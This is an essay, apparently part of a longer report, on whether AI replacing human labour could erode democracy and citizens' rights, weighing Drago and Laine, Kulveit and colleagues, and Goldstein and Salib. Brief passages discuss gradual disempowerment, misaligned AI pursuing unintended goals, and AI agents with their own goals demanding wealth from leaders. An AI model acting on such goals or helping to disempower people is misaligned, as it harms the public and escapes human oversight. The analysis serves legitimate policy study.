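Whether AI income works like industrial income or like oil income could make a large difference to democracy's survival. Suppose a democracy has an income of $40,000 per person, of which $30,000 comes from AI. If the AI income protects democracy as industrial income has, the chance that democracy lasts another 20 years is above 97%, according to Brownlee and Miao's estimates. If it works like oil income and gives no protection, only the other $10,000 counts, and the chance is about 75%. AI income that reached most people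 through wages, shares or secure benefits would probably be closer to industrial income, while profits that a few firms paid straight to the treasury would be closer to oil income.

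## Would rights last if AI made human labour nearly worthless?

Whether the income from AI reaches most people depends partly on what happens to wages, and economists disagree about that.

### How wages could fall

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to replace office workers starting with the most junior. They imagine a system that does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. A firm that buys it will first hire fewer graduates, because that is easier than sacking people. It may wait for a recession before it lays off its existing junior staff. Better systems then replace managers and eventually, perhaps, executives. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and sceptical bosses could slow this down, and they expect robots to take longer to replace manual workers.

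Wages need not fall as soon as machines start taking over tasks. The tasks that still need a person can become more valuable, because the work can't be finished without them. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a graph inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, machines quickly take over most tasks but never all of them, and wages fall sharply before they recover.

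Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, a paper of August 2026, add that people might earn good wages even if AI were better than them at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a firm can use an hour of computing either to earn $500 designing drugs or to do ten hours of a human bookkeeper's work. Using it for bookkeeping would lose the firm $500, or $50 for each hour of human work replaced, so the firm would pay a person up to $50 an hour to keep the books. If better AI doubled the earnings from drug design but was no faster at bookkeeping, the firm would pay up to $100 an hour.

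This works only while computing is scarce and there is something more valuable to do with it. If a firm can buy as much extra computing as it likes for $2 an hour, the machine does an hour of the bookkeeper's work for 20 cents, so the bookkeeper can't charge more than that, and nobody can live on it. Data centres may also compete with people for land and electricity. If they bid up the prices, even $50 an hour might not buy enough food. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge both problems and add that firms might stop hiring people if explaining a task to a human cost more than having an AI system do it.

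Some jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. Rich people may spend more on live music or personal care as machines make other things cheap, so this kind of work could become a larger part of the economy. Drago and Laine respond that although most parents would prefer a human teacher, a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. More generally, demand for human work depends on customers who have money. If only a few owners have it, their demand for human waiters and nurses would probably not create jobs for billions of people.

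Carvalho thinks people may also lose the skills that give them an advantage. In 2023 Google DeepMind's coding system went from matching the median contestant in programming competitions to beating 85% of contestants. Teenagers who read about this may decide not to learn to code. The next generation of human programmers would then be weaker, so the same system would beat more of them without having improved.

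### The labour share in 2026

American workers' share of income has fallen to a record low, but AI is probably not the main reason so far, because much of the decline happened before AI could do many people's jobs. The share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The Federal Reserve official Barr said in November that it had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and begun to fall in 2001, as reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it had mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010.

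Another measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Both measures are below the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite, partly because statisticians define the labour share in several ways.

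Productivity figures do not suggest that machines have replaced workers on a large scale. If employers had replaced one worker in ten without losing any output, output per hour would have risen by 11%. It rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports the economist Gregory Daco's view that the recent productivity gains predate AI.

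Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output falls. If output grows from 100 to 102.1 while total pay grows from 53 to 53.5, workers earn more, but their share drops from 53% to 52.4%. Owners are then getting more of the gains, and Phillips connects the decline in labour's share with a marked worsening in workers' bargaining position over the past five years. If AI does replace many workers, they will already be in a weaker position than their parents were. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital, which would make that replacement easier to notice.

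### From workers to soldiers

Drago and Laine think states and companies look after ordinary people because they need them and because ordinary people have leverage. The pessimistic argument is that AI could remove that need and then weaken the leverage.

Employers and governments would first stop needing workers. Carvalho argues that elites supported public education and health care because production depended on skilled, healthy people who were willing to cooperate. He does not expect moral commitment to sustain that support once the need is gone. Even a feudal lord lived among the steward, the clerk and the blacksmith who ran his estate, and custom bound him to them. An owner whose robots did this work could live apart from everyone else, so Carvalho thinks empathy and a shared national identity would fade.

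If wages collapsed, governments would stop needing most taxpayers and would have to collect much more from AI companies and their customers. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Carvalho expects governments to make a deal with the AI industry, which would gain a say in what the state pays for. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state would lose less by reducing the rights of people who contributed little to its income.

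A government's dependence on human soldiers and police would be the last restraint on it to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues describe two forms of this restraint: troops may overthrow a government that badly mistreats the population it recruits from, or stand aside while others do, and individual soldiers may refuse an order. Automated weapons would weaken both, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that these purchases helped to suppress it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) warns that AI systems can also gradually introduce authoritarian practices into democracies, partly through private companies.

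Rights could erode without anyone planning it. A country that kept human officers and officials might fall behind its rivals, and so might one that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its people. The constitution might stay the same. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a country where people still vote, but politicians depend on AI to draft the laws and even to tell them what the law is. Citizens would still have the legal right to vote, but they would have lost much of their influence.

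Evidence from oil states suggests that governments do not always neglect people whose work they do not need. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Each country received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers' generosity depends on how seriously those rulers take threats to their power, which is a reason to worry if AI would reduce those threats.

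### What abolishing the vote would cost

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the franchise, the rich have reason to break their promises to the poor once the threat of revolt fades. Suppose a successful revolt would cost the rich 100, and in a year of unrest it has a 30% chance of success. Their expected loss is 30, so they would rather pay the poor 20 to prevent it, and they promise to keep paying that amount each year. The next year the unrest has ended, the chance is 6% and the expected loss is 6. Breaking the promise would then save the rich 20 at an expected loss of 6, a net gain of 14. The poor can foresee this, so the promise does not satisfy them.

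If the rich extend the vote instead, the majority can set the payment at 20 every year. To stop paying, the rich then have to abolish the vote, which has its own cost because officers may refuse to join a coup, workers may strike, and the plotters may end up in prison. If that cost is more than 14, the rich do better to keep the vote. In general, the rich gain from abolishing the vote only if the payments saved are greater than the expected loss from revolt plus the cost of abolition. The table applies this rule to invented cases.

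| Situation | Payments saved | Expected loss from revolt | Cost of abolishing the vote | Net gain to the rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrest | 20 | 30 | 25 | −35 |
| Calm | 20 | 6 | 25 | −11 |
| Automated police and army | 20 | 2 | 10 | +8 |
| The same, and most people live on payments | 50 | 2 | 10 | +38 |
| Automated police and army, but rebels have powerful weapons | 20 | 30 | 10 | −20 |

AI could raise or lower the loss that leaders expect from a revolt. Surveillance and automated weapons would make a revolt less likely to succeed, and a strike would do little damage if few people worked. But Goldstein and Salib cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that new technology may put very destructive weapons within the reach of ordinary citizens. Leaders might then have more to fear than they do now, though they would also have a stronger excuse for watching everybody. Goldstein and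 Salib suggest that AI agents with goals of their own might also come into conflict with leaders and demand a share of the wealth. People might not benefit from a settlement between leaders and machines.

If people lost their wages, the rich would probably have to pay more to support them, and so would save more by ending the payments. But economic growth would make the payments easier to afford. A payment of 50 is half of an income of 100 but only a twentieth of an income of 1,000, and owners that rich might not think ending it was worth a coup.

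Abolishing the vote would cost the rich less if machines could replace the officers, officials and engineers who might refuse to help. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the threat of revolt also comes and goes, so the rich may later regret abolishing the vote in a quiet year. If AI made the threat permanently small, they could expect to gain 14 every year, or 140 over ten years, and a one-time cost of 25 would no longer deter them.

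The model treats the rich as one group that cares only about money, which is often wrong. Russian magnates and lesser landowners wanted opposite things from their peasants, and Parliament is unlikely to have granted the first British pensions out of fear of the pensioners. People who believe in democracy may defend it even when they would gain financially from a coup. But the model explains why the loss of wages alone might not end voting rights, and why automating the army would be more dangerous.

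### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib think the pessimists underestimate democracies. They point out that Marx also predicted falling wages and increasingly concentrated power, and that he was wrong because industrial countries created welfare states and passed laws against monopolies. They expect voters to respond to AI in a similar way. People do not want to starve, and if AI replaced most workers, nearly everyone would demand redistribution, not just a poor minority.

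Redistribution would also keep the economy working for people. If the government taxes AI profits and shares out the money, ordinary people remain the main customers, and companies have to make what they want. Kulveit and colleagues feared that markets would increasingly serve AI systems instead.

Goldstein and Salib then reject the comparison with oil states. Beblawi defines a rentier state as one that lives on income from abroad. A government that taxed AI at home would depend on the citizens who owned the AI, because they could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production. The tax would fall on capital instead of labour, but Goldstein and Salib think that makes little difference.

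A lot may depend on who owns the AI. Goldstein and Salib distinguish four possibilities: one dominant system owned by the government, a handful of competing companies, many cheap systems with widespread ownership, and AI agents that own themselves. They criticise Kulveit and colleagues for saying little about ownership. Ownership partly depends on policy, since people who receive a generous income can use some of it to buy shares. The government would then need the cooperation of many citizens.

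But they think a democracy could respond to its people even if one company owned all the AI. They rely on selectorate theory, which starts from how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a leader has 100 to spend and can either hand out money or build something worth 5 to every resident. A dictator who needs five supporters can give each of them 20, so he hands out the money. A leader who needs 50 supporters could give each of them only 2, so she does better to build the thing worth 5 to each. An elected leader needs very many supporters, and the owners of a single company have few votes. A majority could therefore tax the company heavily, regulate it or take it over.

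The argument about rentier states fits Beblawi's definition, but the protection it describes would go mainly to the owners of AI. If a thousand people owned all the AI systems, the state would need only their cooperation. The Habsburg rulers needed Bohemian landlords to collect their taxes, and sided with them when serfs revolted. The definition may also fit some AI economies better than Goldstein and Salib allow. A country that sold AI services to the rest of the world would get much of its income from abroad, and few of its citizens would help produce it. Carvalho expects AI companies to move their profits to tax havens, for instance by charging foreign subsidiaries for the use of their intellectual property. Governments of the countries that bought AI services would then have little to redistribute.

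The argument from elections is more convincing, because a majority can outvote a thousand owners. However, selectorate theory explains what leaders do when they need votes, not why a leader who could manage without votes would keep holding elections, and Kuwait's emir stopped holding them. In terms of the model, Goldstein and Salib assume that abolishing the vote would remain difficult. Most established democracies that found oil survived, which gives this assumption some support, but they still had human armies and, in most cases, working populations.

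Taking over the company could also backfire, because the government would then own the source of its income, as Gulf states own their oil. Goldstein and Salib agree that such a state may stop caring what its citizens think. Giving the shares to citizens would avoid this.

### Institutions that depend on one another

Kulveit and colleagues had considered redistribution in 2025, and their objection applies to Goldstein and Salib's reply. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they wrote, "the burden of aligning the economy is simply shifted onto the state". The government would gain economic power over people as they lost economic influence over it. A democratic culture might not keep the government honest, because AI may come to produce much of what people read and watch, and companies and governments would have reasons to influence it. Hoping that the state will support people,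 or that culture will restrain the state, assumes that some other institution still serves people.

The danger is greatest if the economy, the state and culture all start failing people for the same reason. Suppose each has a one-in-ten chance of doing so. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. If a single cause, such as the falling need for people, produces them all, the chance could be close to one in ten.

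Still, it can be reasonable to rely on one institution to make up for another. British pensioners rely on the government for support they no longer get from employers, and the government has paid pensions for more than a century. Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on elections working in a similar way, whether or not voters have jobs. The history of pensions is only partial evidence that they would, because most working-age adults were earning throughout that time.

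*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of online notes, makes a different objection. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who could pay AI systems to look after their investments. Some humans would therefore stay in control unless the AI was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals people had not intended. The author guesses that AI is ten times less likely to disempower all humans while faithfully serving them than to cause either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe through misalignment. But even if some humans stayed in control, a small group of owners and officials could remove the rights of the majority, just as Louisiana's Black voters lost their rights while other citizens kept theirs.

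According to the same notes, a gradual change would leave time to understand the problem and respond. Korea's history is a reason not to rely on that. Families there took more than a century to exclude their daughters from inheritance, and their descendants eventually did not know that daughters had ever inherited equally. People may also have less leverage by the time they notice a problem, though they have a good deal now. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters who can still win elections and workers who can still strike might slow that progress or set conditions for it.

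### Shares, guaranteed incomes and taxes

Drago and Laine want to spread control of AI widely, so that people keep a role in the economy. If most citizens owned part of the AI industry, they would have an income that did not depend on the government's annual budget, and the government would need them as taxpayers. Cheap AI would make this easier. Carvalho notes that if anyone could run a powerful system at home, the leading companies could not coerce people by cutting them off. However, he thinks elites would lose their reasons to support democracy even then, because they would still not need other people's work.

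The Baltic emancipation is a good argument for ownership. Estonian peasants who gained their freedom without land still owed labour to their lords, whereas peasant farmers in northern Livonia later became much wealthier. But people can lose property too, as Korean daughters did when magistrates failed to enforce the law. Small shareholders might be similarly vulnerable, because someone who owns a millionth of an AI company cannot shut down a data centre the way a pearl merchant could sail away with his ships.

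A guaranteed income would keep people fed and give them time for politics, but it would not in itself make the government need them. A government that could stop the payments could punish opponents by cutting them off. Kuwaitis who lose their citizenship also lose the benefits attached to it and cannot appeal to a court. In the American South, local officials withheld food aid from Black labourers to make them leave.

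Pensions are a better model, since they have survived for generations in countries where pensioners and their relatives can vote. A guaranteed income for everyone would have even more defenders. Like British disability benefits, though, it would be vulnerable to a government that cut payments to future recipients while protecting existing ones. It would be more secure if the same rules applied to old and new recipients and officials could not stop anyone's payments without a hearing before an independent court.

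Taxes on AI could pay for all this, but collecting them may be hard. Besides moving profits abroad, rich families might stop buying and selling much of what they use. Carvalho gives the example of a family that owns a car factory. Today it pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and the things it buys. If it converts the factory to make robots that grow its food and run its house, the government has few transactions left to tax. A tax on property or computing power might work better, because a government can find land and data centres more easily than profits.

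Taxpayers may also try to disenfranchise the voters who tax them. Property taxes that paid for schools gave landowners in the American South one more reason to want Black men off the electoral roll. Norway's government still depends on ordinary taxpayers because it saved much of its oil money. A country without wages could set up a similar fund, but its government would not depend on ordinary taxpayers unless they had other taxable income, such as dividends from shares they owned.

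### Constitutions

A constitutional right can make the vote harder to abolish if somebody will enforce it. The Fifteenth Amendment did far more for Black Southerners once federal officials began to register voters. A written right can also give people something definite to defend, as old privileges did for some Bohemian villages.

Research by Chilton and Versteeg suggests paying particular attention to rights that people exercise through organisations. If unions shrink as jobs disappear, people who receive a guaranteed income could form their own associations. They would need the right to meet and communicate without government surveillance.

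Goldstein and Salib add a problem that older constitutions never faced. If AI agents could vote, whoever could pay for the most computing power could create the most voters and buy an election. They suggest excluding AI systems that simply act for a human, capping other AI systems' share of the vote, or limiting how fast those systems may reproduce. They would put such rules in the constitution so that an ordinary majority could not remove them.

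### Human soldiers and police

A law requiring humans to approve and carry out the use of force would preserve some leverage that does not depend on the value of ordinary work. A government would still have to worry that its soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. In Saint-Domingue, black soldiers changed sides and helped to defeat the army that threatened their freedom.

Human participation protects people only if some participants are willing to refuse, and in many cases too few were. Soldiers stopped the Ross-shire protesters in 1792 and put down repeated Bohemian revolts. German doctors and nurses murdered patients, although no statute required it. Soldiers are probably more willing to refuse when they come from the same communities as the protesters and a court will support them for disobeying an illegal order. The number of people a government needs also matters. If a coup takes 10,000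 soldiers, a few hundred who refuse may be enough to stop it, but if it takes only 20 people to command an automated army, the plotters can choose all of them for their loyalty.

Rivalry between countries makes this safeguard difficult to keep. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate their forces for fear of falling behind, and a government could honestly believe it had no choice. The pressure is weaker for police and troops who serve at home, because they do not have to react faster than a foreign army. A country could therefore keep humans in charge of domestic policing even if it automated much of its defence, though it would need to prevent its leaders from turning the automated weapons on their own people.
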